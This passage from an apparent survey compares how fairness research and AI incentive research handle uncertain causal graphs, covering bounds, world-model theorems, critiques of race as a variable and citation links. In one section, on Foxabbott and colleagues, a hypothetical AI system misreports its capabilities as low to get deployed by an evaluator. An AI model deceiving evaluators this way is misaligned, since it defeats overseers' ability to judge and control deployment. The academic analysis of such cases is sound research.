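with both averages taken from the internal model under decision d. The gap is the change in utility that the system would expect if people with attribute a had had attribute a′ instead. The system "intends" to be fair if the gap is zero for every decision and every c.

Theorem 5 states that, for any system grounded in an environment,

−E_d[Y | a, c] ≤ gap(d, c) ≤ 1 − E_d[Y | a, c]

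and that these bounds are tight, meaning that some internal model that fits all the behaviour reaches each end. Suppose a lender's system has a utility of 1 when a borrower repays and 0 otherwise, and that 70% of non-citizens with a certain record repay. The gap is then between −0.7 and 0.3. In one internal model, none of these people would have repaid had they been citizens. In another, all of them would have. Both fit the data, because the data show each person with only one citizenship. The range has the same form as the one Wu, Zhang and colleagues found when hidden causes could affect everything.

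Average utility is always between 0 and 1, so the interval always contains zero, and no behaviour can show that a system intends to be unfair. The interval is also exactly 1 wide, so at least one end is 0.5 or more from zero. This means no behaviour can show that the system is close to fair either.

Kusner and colleagues ask whether a person would have received a different decision, whereas the gap defined here compares the utility of the same decision in two worlds. A lender's system might predict that every possible decision would turn out slightly better for citizens and still make the same decision about a person in both worlds. An auditor who cares only about decisions may therefore not need to know the gap.

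The proof also shows what information is missing. If the attribute does not affect the other observations,

E[Y(A := a′) | a, c] = (E[Y(A := a′) | c] − E[Y | a′, c] P(a′ | c)) / P(a | c)

and the only unknown on the right is E[Y(A := a′) | c], the average utility if everyone had attribute a′. An experiment that assigned the attribute at random would supply it, as long as the system was grounded in that experiment as well. Researchers can run such an experiment on the race an employer perceives, but not on the race or citizenship a person is born with.

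For direct discrimination, where only the attribute changes and all other observations stay fixed, Bellot and colleagues derive bounds that do depend on behaviour but are hardly more useful. This interval always contains zero too, and its width is 2 − P(c), where P(c) is the share of people with the observations c. If 1% of applicants have the observations c, knowing the agent's behaviour reduces the width from 2 to 1.99.

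Behaviour reveals more about perceived harm. A decision d harms someone, in this sense, if they do badly under d but would have done well under a default decision d₀. If the success rates are s for d and s₀ for the default, then

max(0, s₀ − s) ≤ probability of harm ≤ min(s₀, 1 − s)

The formula printed in the paper gives the range for a different quantity, the probability that both decisions succeed. In the medical system before anyone adds the second drug, with treatment 1 as the default, the probability that treatment 0 harms a patient is between 0.2 and 0.6. The observer can therefore conclude that, according to the system's own model, treatment 0 harms at least one patient in five.

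Harm and fairness both involve counterfactuals about individuals. The system has tried both treatments, so grounding determines their success rates, which limit how much harm is possible. The corresponding average for fairness remains unknown because nobody has tried changing anyone's protected attribute.

### Agents that must have learned a causal model

An earlier result seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent that copes with a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. An observer can in principle reconstruct this model from the agent's decisions.

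The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable by a fixed rule that does not depend on the other variables, such as setting it to 1 or swapping 0 and 1. The agent also faces mixtures, in which each of several interventions happens with some probability. It knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain. If it responds optimally to every mixture, its decisions are enough to identify the graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects utility, including variables it never observes.

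The medical example illustrates how this works. Suppose the second drug reaches only a share q of patients. Without the drug, treatment 1 is better by 0.2, and in model B it is worse by 0.4 with the drug. The preference gap is therefore

0.2 × (1 − q) − 0.4 × q

which is zero when q is 1/3. A system with model B would switch to treatment 0 once the drug reached more than a third of patients, while a system with model A would never switch. An observer who finds the switching point can calculate the size of the gap with the drug, even though the system has revealed only which treatment it prefers. The proof repeats this kind of test with different mixtures until it has pinned down the whole model.

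The theorem also assumes that the observer knows the utility function and that some environments call for different policies. The agent's decision may affect utility directly but not by changing the environment, as with a prediction that nobody acts on, though Richens and Everitt expect they could drop this condition. The result holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes finely tuned cases such as a variable that changes how much utility varies but never its average.

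Agents that are slightly worse than optimal still reveal an approximate causal model. The model may lack weak causal arrows, and its error grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall in utility while that shortfall is small. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find a nearly optimal policy after any such change.

The theorem also limits what agents can learn. Like a fairness researcher, an agent trained only on observations cannot use them to distinguish between causal graphs in the same Markov equivalence class. If the data fit both X → Y and Y → X, and nothing else favours one of them, no training method can make the agent robust to every intervention on X and Y. If an agent were that robust, we could infer the direction of the arrow from its decisions, but the data do not contain that information.

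Richens and Everitt suggest that causal models extracted from capable agents could support fairness methods, and so answer critics who doubt that anyone can obtain the models these methods need. The extracted models would help estimate the average effects of interventions. But the theorem recovers only a graph and its probabilities, not the equations, so it would not settle counterfactuals about individuals, such as whether Bob's income as an immigrant would be 0.7 or 0.3.

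### World models in general agents

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that can pursue many goals in one unchanging environment, instead of agents that are robust to changes. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent sees the current state in full and can get from any state to any other. A goal may consist of up to n steps in order, such as reaching one place and then another. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

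An observer can then estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and notes which one it pursues. For example, the observer could ask it to make a transition succeed either at most k times in a series of attempts or more than k times. The value of k at which the agent changes its choice indicates how likely the transition is. The error in the estimate is at most

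√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with a probability of one half, this gives:

| Steps in the longest goals | Shortfall δ from the best possible agent | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10% | 0.24 |
| 101 | 10% | 0.07 |
| 101 | 90% | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 90% | 0.07 |

Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals, except when it comes to rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the second row's agent could be wrong by 0.005, five times the probability. An agent that only aims for the next state need not have a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy gives no information about the transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to partially observed environments.

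These theorems do not conflict with the limits found by Bellot and colleagues. The world model of a general agent describes what its own actions lead to in the environment it knows, which is close to what grounding already assumes. Models A and B give the same predictions about those outcomes but differ on what happens when someone else fixes the patients' blood pressure. An agent's competence at any number of goals in the original environment need not show which of the two models it has.

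A robust agent needs the right causal model, but an observer must know that an agent is robust to infer that it has one. If model A is true, a system with model B would choose treatment 0 for patients on the second drug, and only 20% would recover instead of 80%. This system is not robust, so the theorem of Richens and Everitt does not apply to it, but its earlier behaviour would not have distinguished it from a robust system.

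Reconstructing a robust agent's causal model also requires observing its decisions under a huge range of interventions. By then the observer has already seen much of the behaviour they wanted to predict. The model is still useful if the agent will later pursue a different objective, because the observer can use it to work out the best policy for that objective too.

Besides observing behaviour, researchers could ask a language model what it would do after an intervention, though Bellot and colleagues warn that its answer may not match its later actions. Researchers can also look inside a system. Richens and Everitt cite a study of a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When the experimenters altered the network's internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions outside its training data.

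### Players with different causal models

A mistaken guess about an agent's model matters most when the agent is also guessing about the observer's. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, extend causal influence diagrams to games in which each player has their own diagram, along with beliefs about the other players' diagrams. (MAIDs are multi-agent influence diagrams.)

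In one example, a person evaluates an AI system whose capabilities are high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The system reports its capabilities, truthfully or not, and wants the person to deploy it. The person can see the true capabilities and wants to deploy only an honest system. But the system has the wrong causal diagram, in which the person sees only the report and wants to avoid deploying a highly capable system.

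In the system's diagram, its best policy is to report low capabilities every time. The person would gain 1 from deploying a system with low capabilities and lose 5 from deploying one with high capabilities, so trusting the report has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, compared with 0 for not deploying. In reality, when capabilities are high, the person sees that the report is false and refuses to deploy. This pair of policies is not an equilibrium in either diagram, so an analyst who assumed that both players shared one diagram would not have predicted it.

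Foxabbott and colleagues do predict it, by working upwards from the deepest level of belief. The system thinks the person expects honest reports and will deploy whenever the report is "low", so its best response is always to report "low". The person, who knows all this and can see the truth, deploys only when the report is accurate. Nash equilibrium is less helpful here, because it allows the person to act at random in the game the system imagines, even though the system believes the person is rational.

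In other work, players are uncertain or disagree about the causal graph. *Causal Games and Causal Nash Equilibrium* (Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante, 2019) studies games in which no player knows the causal model and each updates their beliefs about it. In *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025), each player has private probabilities for several possible graphs, and beliefs about the other players' probabilities.

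All of this work takes the players' beliefs as given, but a real evaluator would have to infer them. In the evaluation example, a system with low capabilities reports "low" whether it thinks the test is about honesty or about dangerous capabilities. So nine times out of ten, a system's report would not show which diagram it was acting on.

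## Is there one true graph to be uncertain about?

An evaluator or an AI system can be wrong about the causal graph only if a correct graph exists. Methods that weight rival graphs, take bounds over them or run experiments to find the true one all assume that one graph over the chosen variables is correct. Some critics in fairness research reject this assumption for race and sex. In incentive research, the modeller's choice of variables can affect whether the graph contains an agent.

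### Can race or sex change on its own?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, start from a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, but within departments the gap disappeared, because women applied more often to departments with more applicants per place. Pearl's model of the case amounts to two equations:

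department = f(sex)

admission = g(sex, department)

To find the direct effect of sex, an analyst can imagine that everyone applied to the mathematics department and compare men with women. The imagined change replaces the first equation and must leave the second unchanged, a requirement called modularity.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that modularity fails here because sex as a social status partly consists of patterns such as more men than women applying to mathematics. If those patterns changed, being a woman would mean something different, and we would have no reason to expect admissions officers to keep treating women as g describes. They call such relations constitutive rather than causal. A cause comes before its effect, whereas August is part of summer in the Northern Hemisphere by definition. Similarly, Sunday Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. But in a modular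 model, all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a temple without changing any of the other effects of being Catholic.

They also argue that these patterns explain why sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes may be irrational or unkind, but earlobes have no wider social meaning. An analysis that isolates the direct effect of sex leaves out the patterns that give sex its social meaning.

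Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, had made a similar argument about race. On this constructivist account, slavery, immigration law and segregated housing created American racial categories, so race is a system of social meanings and not a trait a person has separately from everything else. Asking for the effect of race alone therefore makes no sense, even if the experiment were practical, just as it makes no sense to ask for the effect of being Germany on a country after removing Germany's history, language and institutions.

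Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, consider three views of race. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If society created races, and the concept is worth keeping to fight injustice, Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that an analyst can vary race separately from that purpose. They reject the third view, that race is a biological trait, as scientifically outdated. Kusner and colleagues mentioned adding parents' race to the graph as a cause, but this does not help either because, as *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* points out, parents' race is correlated with the same features one generation earlier.

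### Perceived race and models with a purpose

One reply is to change only the race a decision-maker perceives. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, call this the predominant view in causal inference research. In a version by the statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin, the employer or police officer is the subject of the experiment, and perceived race is the treatment. Nobody has to change an applicant's race, and the applicant's earlier life counts as fixed. The method assumes that each perceived race means the same thing to every decision-maker, and that it doesn't matter how they came to perceive it.

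Kohler-Hausmann replies that race changes how decision-makers see an applicant's other traits, so applicants who differ only by race on paper do not look otherwise identical to them. For example, an employer who knows about segregated schools may read the same high school diploma differently for a black applicant and a white one. Kohler-Hausmann still accepts such experiments as evidence of discrimination, because the experiments reflect a moral view that employers ought to treat these applicants alike.

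This criticism affects how to interpret the experiment more than whether it works. If changing the name on an application changes who gets an interview, the name made a difference, whatever it suggested to the employer. An auditor testing an algorithm can change the recorded race and leave every other input as it was. But such a test leaves out the effects race has had on a person since birth, which counterfactual fairness was designed to capture.

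Another reply is that counterfactual fairness concerns one person at a time. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an individual Catholic can skip Mass without changing Catholicism, and one more woman applying to mathematics would not change what the subject means. But they answer that researchers study individuals to learn about general relationships, which hold between social categories. Their answer is strongest against interventions on whole populations, such as sending every applicant to the same department. For a single person, the analyst still has to say what it would mean for this woman to have been a man.

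A more modest reply treats the model as a tool for a stated purpose. Kusner and colleagues proposed to model "the causal structure of the world", but *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* describes causal models as tools for making explicit the assumptions behind intuitive ideas of fairness. The critics partly agree. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that every causal model reflects somebody's standpoint, and ask modellers to state which concept of race they use, whom they consulted about it and what gets lost when race becomes a variable. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also want researchers to keep building models, but ask for diagrams that show what makes up a category. They give no procedure for judging a predictor from such a diagram, and say that this would also require a moral theory.

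The modest reply seems the best of the three, but it limits what an analyst can do with rival graphs. If one expert means perceived race and another means race from birth, both their graphs may be correct. Giving each graph a probability, or merging their arrows by vote, would combine answers to different questions.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about fairness

Experts who agree on what race means may still disagree about which of its effects are unfair. Russell and colleagues put these moral disagreements on the same list of models as factual ones. In their example of an honours programme, suppose that a student's score is 0.02 for every weekly hour of study, and that students of one race study four hours more on average. The change in a student's score if their race were different depends on both a fact and a moral judgement:

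| Moral view | Race affects study hours | A hidden cause explains the difference |
|---|---|---|
| An effect of race through study hours is unfair | 0.08 | 0 |
| Students are responsible for their study hours | 0 | 0 |

If the experts disagree about whether race affects study hours (the columns), evidence could in principle settle the matter. Until then, an analyst who takes the stricter moral view and thinks both possibilities equally likely can report an expected gap of 0.04. If the experts agree that race affects study hours and disagree only about the moral question (the rows), none of them believes that the gap is 0.04. An analyst who used that average with a tolerance of 0.05 would approve a predictor that one side considers clearly unfair.

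Requiring fairness in every model on the list avoids that mistake, but here it imposes the stricter moral view without an argument for it. It would be better to report each row separately and let whoever is responsible for the decision choose between them. Some methods for learned graphs already allow this, because the analyst lists the legitimate influences separately from the graph.

A factual dispute and a moral dispute can concern the same arrow. Kohler-Hausmann describes a lawsuit against the sheriff of Alamance County, North Carolina, in which a government expert analysed 20,059 traffic stop forms to see whether being Latino affected citations and arrests. The judge objected that the analysis left out factors such as how drivers reacted to the police. If officers' treatment of Latino drivers provoked those reactions, holding them fixed would hide part of the effect. Whether it did is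 a factual question, but whether an officer should be held responsible for reactions caused by other officers' earlier treatment is a moral one. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that the concept of discrimination is both descriptive and evaluative, so causal analysis alone cannot detect discrimination. An auditor who accepts this can still say which parts of a verdict depend on evidence.

### An agent in one graph and not in another

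In incentive research, Kenton and colleagues say that the labels "decision", "utility" and "chance variable" have meaning only relative to the variables in the graph. In the example of the mouse on ice, their procedure for discovering agents labelled the cheese a utility and the mouse's position a chance variable.

The mouse's policy still responds to changes in the ice when the cheese is left out of the graph. In the full graph, this response disappeared once the experimenter stopped position from affecting the cheese. In the smaller graph, position has no effects to remove, so the response remains and position passes that test. Position also passes the other test, because the mouse stops responding if its choice no longer affects its position. The procedure therefore labels position the utility.

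The new label works as long as the cheese is usually on the right, because a mouse that wanted to be on the right would behave the same way. But if somebody moves the cheese to the left, the mouse will go left. Similarly, if a diagram of a recommender left out clicks, it could suggest that the system aims to change users' opinions as an end in itself, and so lead to wrong predictions about what the system would do if clicks no longer depended on opinions.

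Dropping a decision can also pass its label on, to a variable that it affects. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a blueprint determines how a thermometer turns out, which determines whether its readings are correct:

| Variables in the graph | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
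| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

These graphs are consistent with one another, because the thermometer's rule means something different in each of the first two. When the graph includes the blueprint, the rule describes how a blueprint becomes a thermometer. When the graph omits it, the rule describes what kind of thermometer people make, which would change if they measured temperature on another scale.

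Using coarser variables can reveal an agent or hide one. Suppose an algorithm repeatedly picks a slot machine and learns from its winnings. In a graph with separate variables for each round, the first round's choice and winnings are ordinary causes of the second round's policy. Kenton and colleagues remove the first round's choice and winnings and merge the two rounds' rules. This produces an arrow from the rule for winnings to the policy, and the procedure finds an agent. But if a modeller combined the mouse's choice, position and cheese into the single variable "the mouse gets the cheese", the procedure would have no pair of variables to test and would not find the agent.

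This relativity is milder than the constructivist objection. Each choice of variables can have its own correct graph, and the smaller graphs follow from the larger one. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, by contrast, deny that any modular graph over sex and its supposed effects is correct. But incentive researchers also have to avoid constitutive relations. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables that they know how to measure and set, which rules out "race" without further explanation, and to ensure that no value of one variable logically excludes a value of another.

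Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents, one that wants more bicycles in the world and one that wants fewer. If each agent's utility were a node, the link between the two nodes would be logical, not causal. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define utility as a function of the variables and leave it out of the graph. Fairness researchers cannot simply leave out race or sex, because they want to measure its effects.

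### When mechanisms respond to one another

Modularity is half of a broader assumption, the principle of independent mechanisms. This principle holds that changing one variable's rule does not change any other rule, and that knowing one rule gives no information about another. For example, countries differ in how much high ground they have, but the physical law relating altitude to temperature is the same everywhere. Agents break this principle, as the mouse does when it adapts its policy to the ice.

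Kenton and colleagues expect the principle to fail in sociological data, and most fairness data are sociological. Suppose a bank in one town approves 70% of applicants with a language certificate and 20% of those without, and half of the applicants have one. A bank in another town approves 60% of applicants with a certificate and none of those without, so more people take the language test and three-quarters of applicants have a certificate. Both banks approve 45% of applicants overall.

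Some discovery methods compare places like these and select the causal direction in which fewer things differ. In the true direction, from certificate to approval, both the share of people with certificates and the bank's rule differ between the towns. In the reverse direction, the approval rate is the same and only the link from approval to certificates differs. Such a method would therefore select the reverse direction, in which approval causes certificates.

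Other methods use the principle to find the direction of an arrow from a single dataset. One of them, information-geometric causal inference, assumes that the frequency of each value of the cause is unrelated to how steeply the effect rises at that value. This assumption can also fail if people adjust their behaviour to the rule, as applicants may when a bank sets a cut-off.

PC, GES and FCI, which fairness researchers have often used, do not require independent mechanisms. Kasirzadeh and Smart explain that the usual links between data and graph are faithfulness and the Markov condition, under which a variable is independent of its non-descendants given its direct causes. If the rules stay the same while researchers collect the data, these algorithms are not affected by the fact that the rules would have adapted to a change. LiNGAM requires independent noise terms, which is different from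 requiring independent mechanisms.

Agents can still mislead these algorithms in other ways. A good thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature whatever the weather, so the outdoor temperature appears to have no effect indoors, which violates faithfulness. If researchers combine the records from both towns without noting which town each came from, the town becomes a hidden common cause of certificates and approval. Of these algorithms, only FCI allows for hidden common causes.

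Leave-one-out discovery does not need the principle either, because it tests whether rules affect one another. But Kenton and colleagues still need a weaker version to identify the agents, namely that only decision rules adapt to the effects of their variables.

Arrows between rules could also represent part of what Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe. If equal numbers of men and women applied to mathematics, and admissions officers came to judge women differently as a result, a modeller could draw an arrow from the rule for department choice to the rule for admission. The model could then give different answers for a single applicant, to whom the officers have no time to adapt, and for a lasting change in who applies. But no arrow can represent the claim that sex itself would have become a different category.

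## Did the two fields share methods or reinvent them?

Incentive researchers took the definition of counterfactual fairness from fairness researchers. Otherwise, judging by the papers' reference lists and methods, the two fields seem to have developed their ways of handling an uncertain causal graph separately, often from the same older work on causality.

### Who cites whom

The table covers three main papers from each field. The last column refers to a 2019 review of causal discovery by Clark Glymour, Kun Zhang and Peter Spirtes.

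| Paper | Field | Cites Kusner and colleagues | Cites Russell and colleagues | Cites an incentive paper | Cites the 2019 review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | fairness | yes | – | too early | too early |
| Everitt and colleagues | incentives | yes | no | yes | no |
| *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* | fairness | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Kenton and colleagues | incentives | no | no | yes | yes |
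| Bellot and colleagues | incentives | yes | no | yes | no |
| Valério and colleagues | fairness | yes | yes | no | yes |

None of the three incentive papers cites *When Worlds Collide*, the fairness paper on training a predictor under several rival causal models, although it came out more than three years before *Agent Incentives*. Other incentive papers may cite it. The "Russell" whom Everitt and colleagues cite is Stuart Russell, who wrote a book about controlling AI, not Chris Russell, who co-wrote *When Worlds Collide*.

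The lack of citations from fairness research to incentive research is more surprising, because *Agent Incentives* contains a theorem about counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* lists 71 references and Valério and colleagues list 19, but none is an incentive paper. When Valério and colleagues compare their audit with earlier approaches, they discuss four papers, all from fairness research.

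Fairness researchers may have missed a useful distinction that Everitt and colleagues draw between whether an optimal predictor responds to race and whether knowing an applicant's race would make it more accurate. In their university example, a predictor that uses the applicant's high school gains no accuracy from also using race, but it still responds to race through the school. If the university removes high school from the inputs, the predictor no longer responds to race, but knowing an applicant's race would now improve its accuracy. If someone later adds an input correlated with race, the predictor could become more accurate by using it. A designer who chose fair features once and never rechecked them could miss this.

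### How much a reference list can prove

A missing citation is weak evidence that researchers didn't know about a paper, because they can learn about a method in conversation. For example, Everitt and colleagues thank Silvia Chiappa for feedback, and she had published a path-specific version of counterfactual fairness two years earlier. A citation also doesn't prove influence. Kenton and colleagues cite the 2019 review as a guide to causal discovery, but their procedure relies on experiments, while fairness researchers mostly use algorithms that learn from observational data.

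The same idea can also appear under different names. Kenton and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had called mechanism variables "parameter variables" or "regime indicators". Someone who searched for only one of these names would miss work that used the others.

At least one case of independent discovery is documented. Everitt and colleagues proved that the usual graphical test for useless observations cannot be improved, because whenever it fails to rule out an observation, some set of equations makes that observation valuable. They report that after they posted a preprint in 2019, two other teams independently discovered the same result. Elias Bareinboim, a co-author of *Causal Fairness Analysis*, belonged to both of those teams.

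### Shared ancestors

Everitt and colleagues note that an instrumental control incentive corresponds to what Judea Pearl called a natural indirect effect in 2001. This is the effect of one variable on another by way of a third, and fairness researchers use effects of this kind to measure indirect discrimination. For the recommender that shows a polarising post, and for the bank when nobody is a citizen, the two quantities are

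recommender: E[clicks(opinion := opinion under a calm post)] − E[clicks]

bank: E[approval(certificate := certificate under citizenship)] − E[approval]

If the post affects clicks only through opinion, the recommender's clicks fall from 1 to 0, a difference of −1. If citizenship helps people get a language certificate, the share who have one rises from 20% to 80%, and approvals rise from 30% to 60%, a difference of 0.30. Both fields could have taken this calculation directly from Pearl.

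Fairness research suggested a further question about incentives to Everitt and colleagues, who cite two fairness papers on the effects of particular causal paths and leave a matching test for incentives to future work. They also cite a 2019 fairness paper that shows how to choose a good policy while limiting such effects. They note that the paper's method assumes a decision-maker who remembers everything, an assumption their own test for response incentives does not require.

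The bounds show common ancestry most clearly. The lowest possible effect of citizenship on loan approval, when hidden causes may have any strength, has almost the same formula as the smallest preference gap in the medical example of Bellot and colleagues:

bank: P(citizen, approved) + P(non-citizen, rejected) − 1 = 0.48 + 0.14 − 1 = −0.38

medical system: P₁(pressure 1, recovered) + P₀(pressure 1, not recovered) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4

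Here P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities under treatments 1 and 0. Both formulas assume the least favourable outcome in every unobserved case.

Bellot and colleagues credit this way of extracting bounds to James Robins in 1989, Charles Manski in 1990 and Pearl in 1999. They also cite a 1997 paper by Alexander Balke and Pearl on trials in which some patients do not take their assigned treatment. That paper sorts patients into types by how they would respond, much as *PC-Fairness* sorts loan applicants. Bellot and colleagues don't cite the earlier fairness bounds of Wu, Zhang and Wu or the sensitivity analysis of Kilbertus and colleagues.

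Another shared source is a limit on hidden causes that Zhiqiang Tan published in 2006. Schröder and colleagues use a more general version of it in their fairness work, while Bellot and colleagues list Tan's paper among existing methods but don't apply it to agents. Shared sources are therefore enough to explain why a bound on an agent's view of fairness has the same form as an earlier bound in fairness research.

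Philip Dawid influenced the two fields in almost opposite ways. In fairness research, Russell and colleagues cite his 2000 critique of counterfactuals when they warn that some causal assumptions are untestable. In agent incentive research, Everitt and colleagues build on his 2002 paper, which gave influence diagrams a causal meaning, and use these diagrams to define incentives through counterfactuals.

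### The methods compared

| Method | Fairness research | Incentive research | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining counterfactual fairness | Kusner and colleagues | Everitt and colleagues and Bellot and colleagues adapt the definition | borrowed by incentive researchers |
| Using rival models at once | Russell and colleagues train one predictor under all of them | advice to repeat the analysis for each diagram | probably devised independently |
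| Learning graphs from observation | several methods, including the audit by Valério and colleagues | left to future work by Kenton and colleagues | missing from incentive research |
| Discovering graphs by experiment | tests of single arrows, such as studies that vary names on job applications | Kenton and colleagues recover whole graphs and identify agents | largely missing from fairness research |
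| Calculating bounds | bounds on discrimination | bounds on an agent's choices and beliefs | drawn from a common source |
| Using design or background knowledge | used to narrow down a learned class of graphs | used to draw the whole diagram | devised independently |
| Choosing variables | debate over what race and sex mean | advice on measurement, and labels that depend on the variables included | devised independently |

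The entry for rival models is the least certain. Checking a conclusion under several models is a simple idea, and neither field needed to learn it from the other. But only fairness researchers turned it into a training method, perhaps because they already measured how far a prediction changed and could set a tolerance for that change. Incentive researchers usually ask whether an incentive is possible, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't help compare the strength of different incentives.

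A designer who had equations for each diagram could still set a tolerance for incentives. In the recommender with a calm and a polarising post, the expected change in clicks has size 1 in the diagram with an arrow from opinion to clicks and size 0 in the diagram without it. The designer could require this size to stay below a limit in every diagram, as Russell and colleagues do for predictions.

The two fields also took their methods for using background knowledge from different sources. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo and colleagues start with a class of graphs learned from data. They then use rules that Christopher Meek published in 1995 to infer which other arrows follow from the ones an expert already knows. Incentive researchers draw their diagrams by hand, a practice they inherited from decision analysis.

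Starting from data should make it easier to notice when background knowledge is wrong, but one test for this is unreliable. Valério and colleagues suggest that the data support a restriction if it reduces disagreement among the learned graphs, and do not if it increases disagreement. In the Adult census records, they forbade clearly wrong arrows, such as one from occupation to age, and any connections between age, sex, race and native country. Total entropy, their measure of disagreement, rose from 0.496 to 0.666. They explain that the discovery algorithm had assigned high confidence to unrealistic arrows and lower confidence to the plausible ones that remained.

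Critics in fairness research draw on philosophy and social theory to argue about whether race can be a single variable. Kenton and colleagues use general advice on causal modelling to reach a similar requirement for choosing variables, that modellers must know how to measure and change each one. They cite Atoosa Kasirzadeh's paper with Charles Evans on recommenders, but not Kasirzadeh's paper with Andrew Smart on the misuse of counterfactuals about race.

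### People who connect the fields

Kasirzadeh has therefore written in both fields, and so has Chiappa. Chiappa and Carolyn Ashurst, whom *Agent Incentives* also thanks, wrote *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (2022) with Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt. The paper is one of the applications of incentive analysis whose reliability Kenton and colleagues question. Chiappa also wrote two papers with Alexis Bellot about choosing policies from imperfect or mismatched data. Bareinboim, another link between the fields, has co-written fairness research and a paper with Bellot on applying what a model has learned to new environments.

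Bellot's team had a direct connection to fairness research but cited the older statistical sources for its bounds. This suggests that contact between the fields spread the definition of fairness and general causal tools more than it spread specific methods for uncertain graphs. Bellot had already published a paper in 2024 on bounding causal effects when only the Markov equivalence class is known, a problem close to the one Su and colleagues later addressed for fairness. Bellot and colleagues mention that paper in their study of agents, but they don't calculate an agent's choices across such a class.

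Kun Zhang, Bernhard Schölkopf and Dominik Janzing supplied ideas to both fields, but nothing in these reference lists suggests that any of them worked with the incentive researchers. Zhang co-wrote the 2019 review and *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*. Kenton and colleagues cite the review and two other papers that Zhang co-wrote, one of which introduced information-geometric causal inference, a method that relies on the principle of independent mechanisms. Schölkopf and Janzing helped to develop that principle and co-wrote an early paper on causal fairness that Everitt and colleagues cite.

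### Why did the methods diverge?

*Agent Incentives* and Chiappa's work on path-specific fairness both appeared at AAAI, two years apart, and some people worked in both fields. Distance between the research communities is therefore a poor explanation for any lack of shared methods.

A better explanation is that the disputed arrows in the causal graph start from different variables in the two fields. In incentive research, many lead away from the system's decision, such as the arrow from posts to opinions, and a designer can randomise that decision. In fairness research, many lead away from race or sex, and nobody can reassign a person's race. Fairness researchers can retrain their predictors as often as they like, but this reveals nothing about whether race affects schooling.

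Bellot and colleagues' work is a good test of this explanation because the same team asked both kinds of question about the same kind of system. Because the system had tried every decision, they could use its behaviour to narrow down what it might believe about harm, but they could not tell whether it considered those decisions fair. Incentive researchers therefore face the same difficulty as fairness researchers when they ask about a variable that nobody can change.

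Another part of the explanation is that fairness researchers often study court or census records of people they cannot experiment on. Russell and colleagues warn that testing causal assumptions may require "possibly infeasible randomized trials", so learning a graph from the existing records is an obvious alternative. But this does not explain why incentive researchers have neglected the same approach, since recommender companies have detailed logs of their users' behaviour. A more likely reason is that the logs omit the most important variable, the user's opinions, and the standard algorithms for learning a graph assume no hidden causes.

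Legal duties may reinforce the reliance on records, because courts have to judge past decisions. In the Alamance County case, the government's expert had only the forms from the traffic stops and could not repeat the stops with different drivers. But this example doesn't show how much the law has shaped research methods. A legal duty also doesn't specify whether to use a learned graph, an expert's graph or a bound.

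Incentive researchers often want a guarantee before anyone deploys the system, when there may be no behaviour to study. That is why path tests, which need no data, appeal to them. When Bellot and colleagues later assumed that an observer could watch a trained system, they moved from path tests to bounds calculated from its behaviour. Fairness researchers also build predictors before deployment, but they usually have records of earlier decisions about similar people to learn from.

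### Experiments on perceived race

Fairness researchers have their own kind of experiment, the audit study, which includes tests that vary the names on job applications. Suppose researchers send employers 1,000 equivalent applications for each of two racial groups, using names typical of that group, and employers offer 100 interviews to one group and 70 to the other. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, a hidden common cause cannot explain the gap of three percentage points, and chance alone would rarely produce one so large. The study tests whether perceived race affects the decision, which is one arrow in the causal graph, without requiring the full graph.

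Kenton and colleagues would call this an intervention on an ordinary variable, like carrying the mouse to another square for one round. The result shows that the name matters to employers, but not why. An intervention on a mechanism could reveal more. If the employer uses an algorithm, researchers could retrain it on data in which race no longer helps to predict job performance. An algorithm that used race only to predict performance would learn to ignore it, whereas a fixed rule against one group would stay the same. Fairness researchers could therefore adapt part of the experimental method for discovering agents, at least for systems they can retrain.

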